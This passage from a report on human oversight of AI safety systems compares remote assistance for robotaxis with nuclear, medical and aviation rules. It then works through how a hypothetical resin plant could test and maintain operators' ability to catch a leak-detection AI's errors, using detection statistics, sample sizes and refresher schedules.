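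#### How many vehicles per assistant?

None of the seven companies gave a ratio. Waymo came closest, reporting in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent, although some will be parked or charging. The fleet provides more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty.

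Waymo can work with much thinner cover than the resin plant's shared desk, which has two specialists for 12 sites, because its calls are much shorter. Waymo's agents typically spend seconds on a request and then return to a common pool. If every ride led to one 30-second request, each agent would be busy for only 17 minutes an hour. A specialist at the resin desk needs 40 minutes per call, so could take only three calls in two hours, even without a break.

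The calculation depends on how often vehicles request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose this figure. Waymo says that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen. Motional says that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

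#### Can the vehicle reject bad advice?

All seven companies rely on the vehicle to ignore unsafe suggestions. As a counterexample, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents. A Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

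This is only one case, but it points to a weakness in the arrangement. A vehicle can check some advice against its own sensors, so it can wait if an agent suggests a path with a cyclist in it. But vehicles often request help because they cannot interpret their sensor data, and then they have little with which to check the answer. The resin plant's AI would have the same problem if it asked an operator whether a white cloud was steam. It could refuse to open a valve if its sensors showed that doing so was unsafe, but it would have no good way to tell whether the operator was wrong about the cloud.

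Markey also objects in his report that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, and that signals take longer to reach them, 250 milliseconds on average instead of 150. The concern about licences is reasonable, though Waymo trains these agents on local road rules. The delay matters less, because the agents answer questions for a vehicle that is still driving itself, while the research cited in the report suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay is more relevant to Tesla, whose assistants can drive the vehicle, but Tesla did not provide a figure.

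### What other AI-enabled safety systems can borrow

| | Shift technical advisor | Medical physics expert | German technical supervisor | US remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An abnormal event, plus routine study of past ones | The type of procedure and its radiation risk | The vehicle asks for approval or stops | The vehicle asks |
| Qualification | Science or engineering degree, accident training | Competence recognised by a national authority | Engineering degree or technician's certificate, manufacturer's training | Driving licence, company training |
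| Availability | Within ten minutes | Planned involvement, or advice on request | Whenever the vehicle is driving itself | Usually within seconds |
| Authority | Advises the shift supervisor | Responsible for measuring doses, advises on much else | Approves manoeuvres, switches off autonomous driving, decides on restarts | Mostly advice that the vehicle can reject |
| Independence | Free of commercial duties, but less so in a merged post | Outside recognition, though the hospital may be the employer | Appointed by the company, which must report changes to the authority | Works for the company or its contractor |

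The qualification requirements in these rules need the most care when applied to a plant with an AI. Each rule requires knowledge of the hazard it was written to address, and the hazard at such a plant is partly new. If the resin plant borrowed Germany's list of degrees, it could appoint a mechanical engineer who met every condition but did not know how to tell whether the model had drifted. The plant should instead specify the questions the specialist must be able to answer, and accept any background that enables a person to answer them.

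The trigger needs a similar change. The plant would do better to grade by risk, as radiation medicine does, than by level of autonomy, but it has to count the harm a wrong output could cause as well as the hazard it already knows. The AI that looks for gas leaks would then need close expert involvement even in advice mode, while an AI that only schedules deliveries of paint drums would not, however autonomous it was.

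Germany's restart rule would work at the resin plant almost unchanged. The plant's operators already have to find out why the AI isolated a section before they restart it, and the German rule would add a written record. Under the rule's exception, if waiting became more dangerous than moving the batch, the shift would make the plant safe first and investigate afterwards from the recorded data. Without this exception, operators would have to choose between following the rule and taking the safer action.

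Locking accounts, as Waymo does, is an easy way to enforce a division of authority. The resin plant's software could allow only the functional safety specialist to approve a restart after an unexplained isolation, and only someone with a current certificate to install a new version of the model. The emergency controls must stay open to every operator, because otherwise a lapsed certificate could stop someone from closing a valve.

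Zoox handles a shortage of specialists by monitoring how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, taking robotaxis out of service, calling in more staff or transferring work to another centre. The resin plant's shared desk could do the same. For example, when both specialists have been busy for an hour, the desk could ask sites that have not yet started a batch to wait, which would reduce new calls before the queue became dangerous.

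Independence is harder to arrange, and the nuclear advisor is the best model for it. At the resin plant, the functional safety specialist should not report to the production manager, who loses money for every hour a section stays closed. The specialist should also have regular work that keeps them in practice, such as reviewing every isolation and false alarm across the 12 sites. The plant should check whether the rota gives the specialist other emergency duties, because a specialist who is also the fire warden will be busy elsewhere during a leak.

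The availability figures are the hardest to apply elsewhere, so the resin plant still has to calculate its own. Ten minutes suited a reactor accident that developed over hours, and one agent can cover 43 vehicles only because a car can usually pull over and wait.

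## How to test whether operators and their support can do the job

The resin plant plans to move its leak-detection AI from advice mode to veto mode. Its operators have finished their training, and the plant has a shared desk of AI specialists and a functional safety specialist on call. Before the switch, it still needs to know whether the operators can catch a wrong decision within the 60 seconds that veto mode allows, and what they do when a specialist doesn't answer.

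Its existing records cannot settle this. An attendance list only shows who was in the room, and Gan and Gan note that course hours do not show that anyone has learned to do the task. A quiz tests what operators can recall when a question prompts them. An operator may know that the AI mistakes steam for gas on cold mornings and still not think of it on a cold morning with 40 seconds left. A quiz therefore cannot replace a test of the task itself, though failing one is a good reason to postpone that test. Self-rated confidence can be too high, as it was among the Macquarie drivers, or too low.

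### Naming the failure and the deadline

Gan and Gan advise an organisation to specify the class of error, when people must detect it, and what information they will still have. "Operators can spot leaks" is too vague to test. For veto mode, the resin plant might instead write: "The AI announces that it will dismiss a real leak. The operator vetoes this within 60 seconds, using the camera picture and the gas detector readings."

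The plant also has to decide how much it expects of its operators. Taking over and detecting errors are two possible aims. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding one, "synergy", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Veto mode depends on error detection, so testing only whether operators can take over would not be enough.

The time limit in a test should be shorter than the real deadline. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of its evaluation of a new reactor design, gives an example. A risk analysis showed how much time crews would have for the most important operator actions, about 30 minutes in the tightest case. The designer set a margin in advance, and a crew that finished in time but used up the margin would have failed the scenario. The resin plant's test could similarly require a veto within 45 seconds.

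### The AI working, silently wrong and absent

The test, like the training, can use recordings of past alarms. Operators must not have seen the test recordings, so the plant should set some aside before training begins. If it has too few recordings of real leaks, it can make seeded faults, for example by adding a recorded leak to footage of a different pipe.

Seeded faults only measure how well people detect the kind of fault that testers introduce. AFGROW's guidance on crack inspection says that cracks almost everyone finds, or almost everyone misses, reveal very little about detection ability. Similarly, operators would score well on a test full of large leaks, but the scores would tell the plant almost nothing about how well they detect leaks. The plant's requirement should specify the size of leak, because "90 percent of leaks" could refer to leaks of any size.

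Operators then judge cases under three conditions.

| Condition | What the operator sees | What the plant learns |
|---|---|---|
| AI working | A correct verdict and the readings | Whether operators leave good decisions alone |
| AI silently wrong | A confident but wrong verdict, with no warning, and the readings | Whether they catch its errors |
| AI absent | The readings only | Unaided performance |

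The plant should score operators separately on the leaks that the AI wrongly dismisses. Suppose the AI dismisses 4 percent of real leaks. Operators let it isolate 99 percent of the leaks it recognises, but catch only 40 percent of those it dismisses. Together they deal with 0.96 × 0.99 + 0.04 × 0.40, or about 97 percent of all leaks. This overall score is high even though operators miss 60 percent of the dismissed leaks, the cases for which the plant gave them a veto.

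Tests without the AI should use cases like those in which the plant would actually lose it. Gan and Gan observe that an AI that fails because conditions have moved outside its coverage leaves people with unfamiliar cases. The recordings should therefore include fog, scaffolding and new equipment. If the AI and the operator's display share a gas sensor, they should also include readings from that sensor after it has drifted.

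All three conditions need clean cases as well as leaks, because an operator who vetoed every dismissal would catch every leak. Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*, make the same point about NASA's inspections of spacecraft parts, where calling everything a flaw gives 100 percent detection. Prosser (2023) notes that a flaw-detection study from the 1970s included no flawless specimens from which to estimate false calls.

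### Integrated system validation

Judging recordings tests one person at one task. The fullest existing model for testing equipment, software, procedures and people together is integrated system validation, which nuclear plants use for new control rooms. Crews work through accidents in a realistic simulator. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) set out a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The current criteria are in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711; O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012). The NRC still referred to this guide for detailed review procedures in new guidelines in January 2026.

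The NRC expects the company that proposes a design to follow rules such as these:

- *Scenarios.* They must include failures of sensors, automation and displays, tasks with no detailed procedure, sudden jumps in workload, and contact with support centres. The company must not favour scenarios that are familiar, easy to run or likely to go well.
- *Testers.* Nobody on the validation team may have worked on the design.
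- *Participants.* They should be typical operators, and the company should avoid designers, crews with a good reputation and people who took part in earlier evaluations. They train as ordinary staff would, until their performance stops improving, but not on the test scenarios.
- *Pass marks.* The company states a criterion for each measure, the basis for it, and whether it decides the result or only helps to explain it. Time to complete a task might decide the result, for example, while a workload questionnaire helps to explain it.
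- *Analysis.* Somebody other than the original analysts checks the results. The company also records the limits of the test, such as the absence of any conflict between safety and production in a simulator.

If a crew misses a deciding pass mark, the company must resolve the problem before it accepts the design.

#### A crew of three for twelve reactors

NuScale, an American reactor designer, wanted to run 12 small reactors from one control room. It began with crews of six. In August 2016, two crews each completed three demanding scenarios, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A full validation followed, with three crews and 12 scenarios (summarised in NuScale, 2020). NuScale then proposed to halve the crew to three and remove the shift technical advisor, the engineer the NRC added to crews after Three Mile Island.

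The NRC's evaluation of that proposal, published in NuScale (2021), shows how the rules work in practice. The crews faced three new scenarios that included automation failures. NuScale designed one to be stressful by making damage to a reactor core unavoidable. The crews' 30 hours of simulator training beforehand covered only three of the 20 events in the test. They completed every task except one administrative task with no time limit, which a crew had put aside to deal with a disturbance. Average workload for each position was between 10 and 28 out of 100, and situation awareness scores averaged 97 percent. The NRC accepted the smaller crew, partly because the displays and a second senior operator could do the advisor's work.

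The test had two weaknesses. First, all the participants had taken part in the earlier validation, which NUREG-0711 advises against. The NRC was satisfied that NuScale had chosen them for their availability and location, and that they had not seen the new scenarios. Second, all three operators were in the control room from the start, although the staffing plan allows one of them to be elsewhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale said that its reactors need no operator actions in the accidents they are designed to withstand, and few in rarer ones. The NRC agreed that two operators could manage without the third. That argument may be good for a reactor that largely protects itself, but it doesn't apply to a plant where operators have 60 seconds to respond.

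#### When the specialist is late

The resin plant should therefore test what happens when someone the operators need is unavailable. In nuclear validation, testers play the people outside the control room and answer from a script. The plant can do the same with the fog scenario, in which operators can wait at most 30 minutes for an AI specialist. The specialist answers at once in one version and calls back after 50 minutes in another, and in the third nobody answers.

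When the 30 minutes are up, the team must stop the feed and start cooling the batch without asking a manager. A team that keeps redialling has failed, even if the simulated batch stays safe. Teams will talk to one another afterwards, so each should get a different mix of versions, in a different order.

The specialists should be tested too. The plant can send the shared desk two separate weeks of sensor data, one with drift deliberately added, and check whether the desk can tell which is which within the 40 minutes it normally has for a call. In a restart test, the AI specialist and the functional safety specialist should have to decide together whether to restart, using the real phone numbers, accounts and passwords.

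A company with a simple system can run a smaller test programme than a nuclear plant needs. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026), Morrow and Hughes Green, two psychologists at the NRC, still treat integrated validation as central but describe a newer approach in which the depth of the NRC's review depends on a design's novelty and importance to safety. For the resin plant, a desktop simulator and a few days of staged shifts are probably enough.

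### A score that separates skill from caution

Suppose two operators judge the same recordings without the AI. Operator A recognises 90 percent of the leaks but raises the alarm on 40 percent of the clean recordings. Operator B recognises 60 percent of the leaks and raises the alarm on 5 percent of the clean recordings. A catches more leaks, but this could be because A is more willing to call any recording a leak.

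Signal detection theory offers a way to tell. It assumes that each case gives the operator an impression of some strength, and that leaks give stronger impressions than steam on average. For both, the impressions follow bell curves of equal width. The operator raises the alarm whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. The measure d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

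d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of leaks the operator recognises. The function z, which is built into spreadsheets, converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645.

Operator A scores 1.282 − (−0.253) = 1.535 and operator B scores 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.898, so B is better at telling leaks from steam. If B raised the alarm as readily as A, with false alarms in 40 percent of clean cases, B would recognise 95 percent of the leaks. B needs to be told that a needless isolation is better than a missed leak. A needs more practice with recordings, but a pass mark based on hits alone would have sent B back for training instead.

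To detect 90 percent of leaks with false alarms in no more than 5 percent of clean cases, operators need d′ = 1.28155 + 1.64485 = 2.926, which is demanding. If the plant can tolerate false alarms in 20 percent of clean cases, the required d′ falls to 2.123.

A perfect score makes d′ infinite, so analysts commonly add half a case each to the hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. d′ also doesn't measure speed, so the plant should count a correct veto that arrives after the deadline as a miss.

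### What the AI adds

Under the same theory, the squares of d′ for independent sources of evidence add up to the square of their combined d′. An organisation can use this to calculate how well people and an AI should perform together and compare that with their actual performance. The table uses Gan and Gan's numerical example, part of a wider model of how much skill to keep in reserve. The false-alarm rate is 5 percent throughout, and the hit rate for the AI alone is derived from its d′.

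| Who judges | Hit rate | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| AI alone | about 80% | 2.500 | 6.25 |
| People with the AI | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

Suppose the resin plant's operators and AI got these scores. The operators would exceed the 90 percent target when tested with the AI working, but would miss half of the leaks without it. The plant could keep training them, or tell them to raise the alarm more readily whenever the AI is out of service. With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, they would find 78.9 percent of leaks with no gain in skill. But they would also make about three needless isolations in a month without the AI, instead of one, if 200 of the AI's 240 flags a year are false.

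Now suppose that operators with the AI find only 82 percent. The square of their d′ is then about 6.56, so the AI has added only 3.85 of a possible 6.25 to the operators' own 2.71. They do hardly better than the AI would alone. They may be deferring to it, or they and the AI may be relying on the same evidence. Part of the gap may also arise because the AI shows only its verdict, not how sure it is. The silently wrong cases help to separate these explanations. If operators accept the AI's dismissal of leaks that they can recognise without it, they are deferring. If operators and AI together score clearly below the AI alone, the operators must be overruling good decisions.

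The plant should also score the AI alone on recent cases. A drop in its d′ means it has become worse at telling leaks from steam, even if it has shown no fault.

### How many cases are enough

Test scores are partly luck. With n faulty and m clean cases, a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F, the usual approximation for the standard error of d′ is:

SE = √[ H(1 − H) / (n φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (m φ(z(F))²) ]

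Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the standard error is about 0.25. The true d′ could easily lie anywhere between 1.16 and 2.13, which at the same false-alarm rate means a hit rate between roughly 30 and 70 percent. Such a test can show that these people's d′ is far below 2.926, but not whether they have improved slightly since last month. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases because false alarms are rare. Clean recordings are usually easy to collect, and using 400 of them reduces the standard error to 0.16.

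Some tests record only whether a person succeeded. *Data Points*, a column from the standards organisation ASTM, explains how the aerospace industry qualifies inspectors to find cracks. An inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 has shown a detection rate of at least 90 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This is because someone with a true rate of exactly 90 percent would find all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, which is less than 5 percent. The result holds only if the trials are independent and the cracks are of the same type and size.

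An inspector who misses one of the first 29 may try 17 more and qualify with 45 out of 46. This second chance makes the test slightly easier than it looks. The table shows this by giving the probability that people of different true ability would pass.

| Test | True rate 90% | True rate 95% | True rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 cases, no misses | 4.7% | 23% | 75% |
| 29 cases, then 17 more after a single miss | 7.2% | 37% | 93% |
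| 46 cases, at most one miss | 4.8% | 32% | 92% |
| 61 cases, at most two misses | 4.9% | 41% | 98% |

All these tests often fail competent operators. An operator who catches 95 percent of leaks, well above the requirement, would fail the shortest test about three times out of four. Longer tests are only slightly fairer. The plant should set the number of cases and allowed misses beforehand, because if it keeps adding cases until an operator passes, the result no longer gives 95 percent confidence that the operator meets the requirement.

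The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To show with 95 percent confidence that an operator raises them in no more than 5 percent of clean cases, the plant needs 59 clean cases with no false alarms.

A few simulator runs can prove only a little. If two crews succeed in three scenarios each, as in NuScale's tests, six successes out of six only demonstrate a success rate of at least 61 percent. The case for such a design has to rest mainly on how hard the scenarios were, how much time the crews had to spare and how little the plant depends on the crews. The NRC accordingly asks for the "statistical and logical bases" of the conclusion.

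### Twenty operators

If each of the resin plant's 20 operators faces one staged leak and all of them catch it, the plant has shown a success rate of at least 86 percent. Showing 90 percent would take nine more successes, but if those all came from the best operator, they would mostly measure that operator's skill.

Repeated trials by one person count for less because they share that person's eyesight, habits and misunderstandings. Suppose 18 of the 20 operators always catch a certain kind of leak and two never do. Twenty-nine trials with one of the 18 would produce a perfect score and reveal nothing about the other two. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for this:

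effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of trials per person, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. The plant can estimate ρ from a pilot. If it is 0.1, then 200 trials are worth:

- about 105 independent trials if 20 operators do 10 each;
- about 41 if five operators do 40 each;
- fewer than 10 if one operator does them all.

Using one recording for everybody causes a similar problem, since an unusually obvious leak would raise all 20 scores together.

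For aerospace inspections, Koshti and colleagues describe qualifying the method and a specific inspector together. Qualifying each operator this way at the resin plant would take 29 leaks and 59 clean cases, or about an hour and a half at a minute each. But if all 20 operators had a true detection rate of 95 percent, only four or five would be likely to pass on the leaks alone. It is more practical to set the main pass mark for the group and use individual scores to find people who need help. The plan below does this, with suggested numbers for an invented plant.

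| Part of the test | Cases | Pass mark, fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| AI absent | 10 leaks and 20 clean cases per operator | Group d′ of at least 3.4 |
| AI silently wrong | Three wrong dismissals per operator, among 37 correct decisions | At most one of the 60 missed, with each veto within 45 seconds |
| AI working | The 37 correct decisions | Operators veto no more than 5 percent |
| Late or absent specialist | One staged shift for each team | Every team reaches the safe state in time |
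| Specialists | Data with and without drift, and one joint restart decision | Correct answers within the time planned for a call |

The first pass mark is 3.4 instead of 2.926 to allow for sampling error. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a score of 3.4 means finding about 96 percent of the leaks. There are too few staged shifts for statistical analysis, so the plant should treat any failure as a fault to fix and then repeat the scenario with a different team.

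Operators are most likely to fall short on the second row, because people readily accept a machine's verdict when it is stated confidently. If they miss ten of the 60 wrong dismissals, the plant should keep the pass mark where it is. It could have a separate gas detector block any dismissal when the detector's readings are high, then test again, or it could stay in advice mode.

### People who expect a fault

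One objection to staged tests is that they overstate how well operators perform on the job. An operator taking a test knows that a fault is coming, whereas one on an ordinary night shift has less reason to expect a fault because the AI has been right for months.

The objection is sound, and the NRC's guide describes several such effects. Participants may try harder because somebody is watching, or give the answers they think the testers want, and testers may give hints without meaning to.

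Part of the effect arises because people who expect a fault are more willing to report one. This raises both hits and false alarms, so d′ largely corrects for it. They also pay closer attention, which d′ cannot correct for. Mixing three wrong decisions with 37 correct ones helps a little, but that error rate is still far higher than operators should meet at work.

The better remedy is to test operators without notice. During its last three months in advice mode, the plant could play one recorded leak to each operator on an ordinary shift, along with false advice to dismiss it. Operators would know that these tests happen but not when. Someone outside the shift must watch the real sensors throughout and be able to end the test at once. The conventional trip must stay active, and operators must treat every case as real until that person tells them otherwise.

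If operators catch 95 percent of such leaks in the announced test but only 14 of the 20 on shift, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the plant should base its decision on the on-shift result. Even that result may be too favourable, since a real failure might come after two quiet years. Failing a staged test is therefore more trustworthy evidence than passing one, because operators who miss a leak when they expect it will probably also miss one that comes without warning.

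## Keeping operators competent as practice disappears and the AI changes

Suppose the resin plant's operators pass every part of the test and the plant switches its leak-detection AI to veto mode. Two years later, the AI has had four updates and misses fewer leaks. Three of the 20 operators have left, and the others have rarely worked through a case from the first reading to the closed valve. The test result is no longer good evidence of how well the current operators work with the current AI.

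### How a better AI can leave operators less skilled

Such a decline can happen in a careful organisation as well as a neglectful one. Gan and Gan modelled an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. In each period, the organisation decides how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much training to buy. It tries to minimise the sum of these costs and the harm from undetected errors. It bears all of that harm itself, so it gains nothing by being careless.

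A better checker catches more of the errors that skilled people would have caught, so extra human skill prevents fewer misses while the checker works. The organisation therefore pays for less skill. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after a long period of working well. These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs, failure rates and rates of forgetting, not from measurements in a real organisation.

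| Checker | Routine work kept as practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, staff have lost nearly all their skill by the time they need it, and detect few more errors than the 12.6 percent that people with no training for the task would detect. The organisation then starts to rebuild that skill and recovers most of it within ten periods. But this assumes the organisation knows the checker has failed. If the resin plant's AI kept giving confident verdicts while missing leaks, nobody would know that retraining was urgent.

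The best checker is still worth having on average. Over a long simulated history, the organisation that uses it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. During failures, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. An organisation that can tolerate occasional bad periods might accept this. The resin plant, where one missed leak could kill someone, should instead set a minimum detection rate that operators must be able to reach without the AI at any time. In the model, a 50 percent minimum adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 percent with the best one.

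Incentives can make the problem worse. If an organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 percent of the harm, it keeps so little skill that its staff detect 23 percent of errors at the first failure, instead of 50 percent. At the resin plant, the person accountable for safety should therefore set the hours of practice, because the production manager sees the cost of practice every month but almost never sees the benefit.

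The model's main result depends on the assumption that a good checker can substitute for human skill. Gan and Gan accept that some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and a better tool of that kind might lead an organisation to keep more skill. The resin plant can't know in advance which case applies, but it can find out by testing its operators without assistance after each major improvement to the AI.

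### How much skill to hold in reserve

Retraining that starts when the AI fails does nothing for leaks that occur before it takes effect. Operators need enough skill at the start to last until then:

starting skill = required skill / q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period, and L is the number of periods between the failure and the first benefit from new training. Suppose operators lose 10 percent of their skill each period (q = 0.9), new training first helps four periods after the failure (L = 4), and the task requires a skill of 1. They must meet that requirement when the AI fails and for the next three periods, so they need to start at 1 / 0.9³ = 1.372. If they started at 1, their skill would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729.

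To turn these units into detection rates, the plant can use the scale in Gan and Gan, which squares d′ and subtracts what untrained people would score. Detecting 90 percent of leaks with 5 percent false alarms requires a skill of 8.31. To still have that skill three periods later, operators would need to start at 8.31 × 1.372 = 11.4, which means detecting about 96 percent of leaks. Operators who started at 90 percent would end at about 81 percent.

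The plant can reduce the reserve by speeding up its training. If new training took effect after two periods instead of four, the required starting skill would fall from 1.372 to 1.111. If new training still took effect after four periods, a course the plant had already booked that adds 0.2 to skill two periods after the failure would reduce the requirement to 1.125.

Turnover has the opposite effect. If an untrained recruit replaces one operator in 20 each period, the surviving share falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the starting requirement rises to 1.60. This figure still understates the risk because the formula treats the team's skill as a single stock, while the skill of the other 19 operators is of little use to a recruit who is alone on the night shift.

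The total time the AI is out of service matters less than how the outages are spread. If the plant's AI is off for one day every quarter, operators get regular practice without it. If it is off for 12 days in a row every three years, its availability is the same, but operators face a long outage with no recent practice.

Holding skill in reserve is only one way to cover an outage. Gan and Gan describe several others, each of which has an equivalent at the resin plant:

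- a second check that still works, such as separate gas detectors;
- delay, for example by not starting the next batch until the AI is back;
- suspension, which means stopping the feed and cooling the batch;
- qualified help that arrives before the next important decision;
- more false alarms. In the model, allowing them in 20 percent of clean cases instead of 5 raises detection at the first failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent for the organisation with the best checker. It also roughly halves the skill needed to detect 90 percent of errors, from 8.31 to 4.26.

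If one of these gives enough protection, the organisation may need little or no reserve. The resin plant can suspend production quickly, but its pipes still contain a reactive liquid that can leak, so it would need either working gas detectors along all the pipes or operators who can still recognise a leak.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

US regulations set minimum amounts of practice for reactor operators and airline pilots. eCFR's *Licenses* (10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59) requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full plant tour and the shift handovers, before resuming the job.

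Operators also go through a requalification programme, which lasts up to 24 months and then starts again. It includes a written examination and an operating test every year. Under the standard programme, operators practise some events every year, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, including a malfunction in an automatic control system and a failed nuclear instrument. Operators at the resin plant should practise their equivalents of those last two faults more often, because they are most likely to miss a fault when an AI or a sensor is wrong without warning.

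An operator could meet the minimum number of shifts with 56 uneventful hours, because the eCFR defines active performance by the person's position on the shift crew, not by the faults they handle. Those hours keep the operator familiar with the plant, but only the drills and the annual test provide practice in handling a fault.

eCFR's *Pilot qualification* (14 CFR 121.439) requires pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aeroplane within the preceding 90 days. They may do these in an approved simulator. A pilot who has lapsed must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. This stricter requirement is sensible because a pilot who has been away may still manage a normal take-off but have lost the ability to handle a failure.

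The NRC now lets some nuclear plants propose their own rules for keeping operators in practice. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes Part 53, an optional and less prescriptive licensing route. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, a plant that takes this route designs a programme to keep its operators proficient and to restore proficiency when they lose it. The NRC must approve the programme. Operators take an examination at least every 24 months, and those who fail come off licensed duties until they have retrained and passed.

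This approach lets a plant count the tasks that matter instead of shifts, which suits a highly automated plant better. But a company under financial pressure may argue for a low minimum. The NRC can reject one that is too low, but nobody has to approve the resin plant's programme, so the plant should put its minimum in writing before it switches modes.

### Encouraging practice without measuring it

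The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines on manual flying instead of requiring a minimum amount. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) encouraged airlines to promote manual flying "when appropriate". The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had not checked whether its advice had led airlines to offer more opportunities to do so.

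The FAA estimated that automation was in use for 90 percent of flight time. The auditor also cited a 2010 study in which pilots averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 points out of 5 on the manoeuvres tested, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standards. Opportunities for practice were shrinking too, as seven of the ten busiest US airports significantly increased their use of arrival procedures that rely on automation between 2010 and 2013.

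Training in monitoring had similar gaps. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors told the office that they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring beyond listening for call-outs, where pilots say aloud what they have done or noticed.

Regulators have since given more detailed advice. A later FAA alert recommended covering manual flying in operating policy, ground training and proficiency checks, and in 2022 the FAA published extensive guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) updated a 2013 bulletin but still only recommends manual practice. It reports that some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

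EASA is more cautious than the FAA about manual flying on commercial flights, and wants airlines to assess carefully when it is suitable. It also tells them to use flight data to monitor how manual flying affects precision, and to adjust their policies accordingly. This partly provides the measurement that was missing in 2016. An airline would also need to record how much each pilot flies by hand, because otherwise it could not tell whether a fall in precision was caused by lack of practice.

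### Events that should reopen the assessment

The IET warns that AI makes a system more complex, so changes made while it is in service can harm its integrity. It recommends configuration control, which means tracking and approving every change to the hardware, software, data and algorithms. The resin plant should put its training material and test recordings under the same control, because an update can immediately make them wrong.

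Germany's ordinance on driverless vehicles, from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, is stricter and requires permission from the federal motor transport authority for any change to an approved vehicle before use. The resin plant has no equivalent authority to ask, so it needs its own list of events that trigger a new assessment.

| Event | What may no longer be true | What the plant should do |
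|---|---|---|
| Model update | Operators know how this AI tends to fail | Show them the cases in which the old and new versions differ, then repeat the test with a silently wrong AI |
| Wider operating domain | The test recordings resemble the work | Collect recordings from the new area and test operators on them without the AI |
| Higher level of autonomy | The list of tasks and the practice figures are correct | Repeat the whole analysis, the training and the tests |
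| Staff turnover | The group's score describes the people now on shift | Test each recruit, and repeat the team exercises |
| Near miss | The operators, displays and protections work as planned | Find out which one failed, and give the same case to other teams |
| Loss of a specialist or the supplier | Somebody can answer within the planned time | Test the replacement, and return to advice mode if nobody can answer in time |

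An update that improves the AI still belongs on the list. For example, a new version might no longer mistake steam for gas on cold mornings but miss more leaks in strong wind. Its overall accuracy would be higher, but operators would keep checking its outputs most carefully on cold mornings. They would need to see examples of the new errors before one occurred on shift. If a security update cannot wait for this, the plant can install it at once and run the AI in advice mode until operators have learned how the new version fails.

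The effects of small updates can also add up. Four updates might each change 2 percent of the AI's verdicts, too few to prompt a new test, but together change nearly 8 percent. The plant should therefore compare each new version with both the version it replaces and the version on which operators last took the full test.

A near miss is any event in which one protection failed and another prevented harm, even if the operators did well. For example, if an operator vetoes a wrong dismissal 57 seconds into a 60-second window, the plant should find out why it took so long. If the operator needed a reading that was two screens away, the plant should move the reading instead of retraining everyone.

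Gradual loss of practice is not on the list because no single event marks it. Only a test at fixed intervals will reveal it.

### Refreshers and records at the resin plant

The plant can use the reserve formula to choose a first interval between refreshers. Suppose its operators start with a d′ of 3.4, the pass mark for the group, and lose 10 percent of their skill each quarter without practice. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, they would detect 96 percent of leaks at the start, 92 percent after six months, just under 90 percent after nine months and 87 percent after a year. A refresher every six months would keep them above 90 percent. But the loss rate is an assumption, and at 20 percent a quarter they would fall below 90 percent within six months.

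The plant will struggle to measure how quickly its operators lose skill. In its test without the AI, the 20 operators judge 200 leaks and 400 clean cases between them. A six-month loss of the size assumed here would be only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference between two such tests, so a measured drop of that size could easily be due to chance. If the 12 sites that share the desk of AI specialists pooled their results, the same loss would be about 4.5 times the standard error. Every site should test operators before each refresher, because a test straight afterwards mainly measures what the refresher taught.

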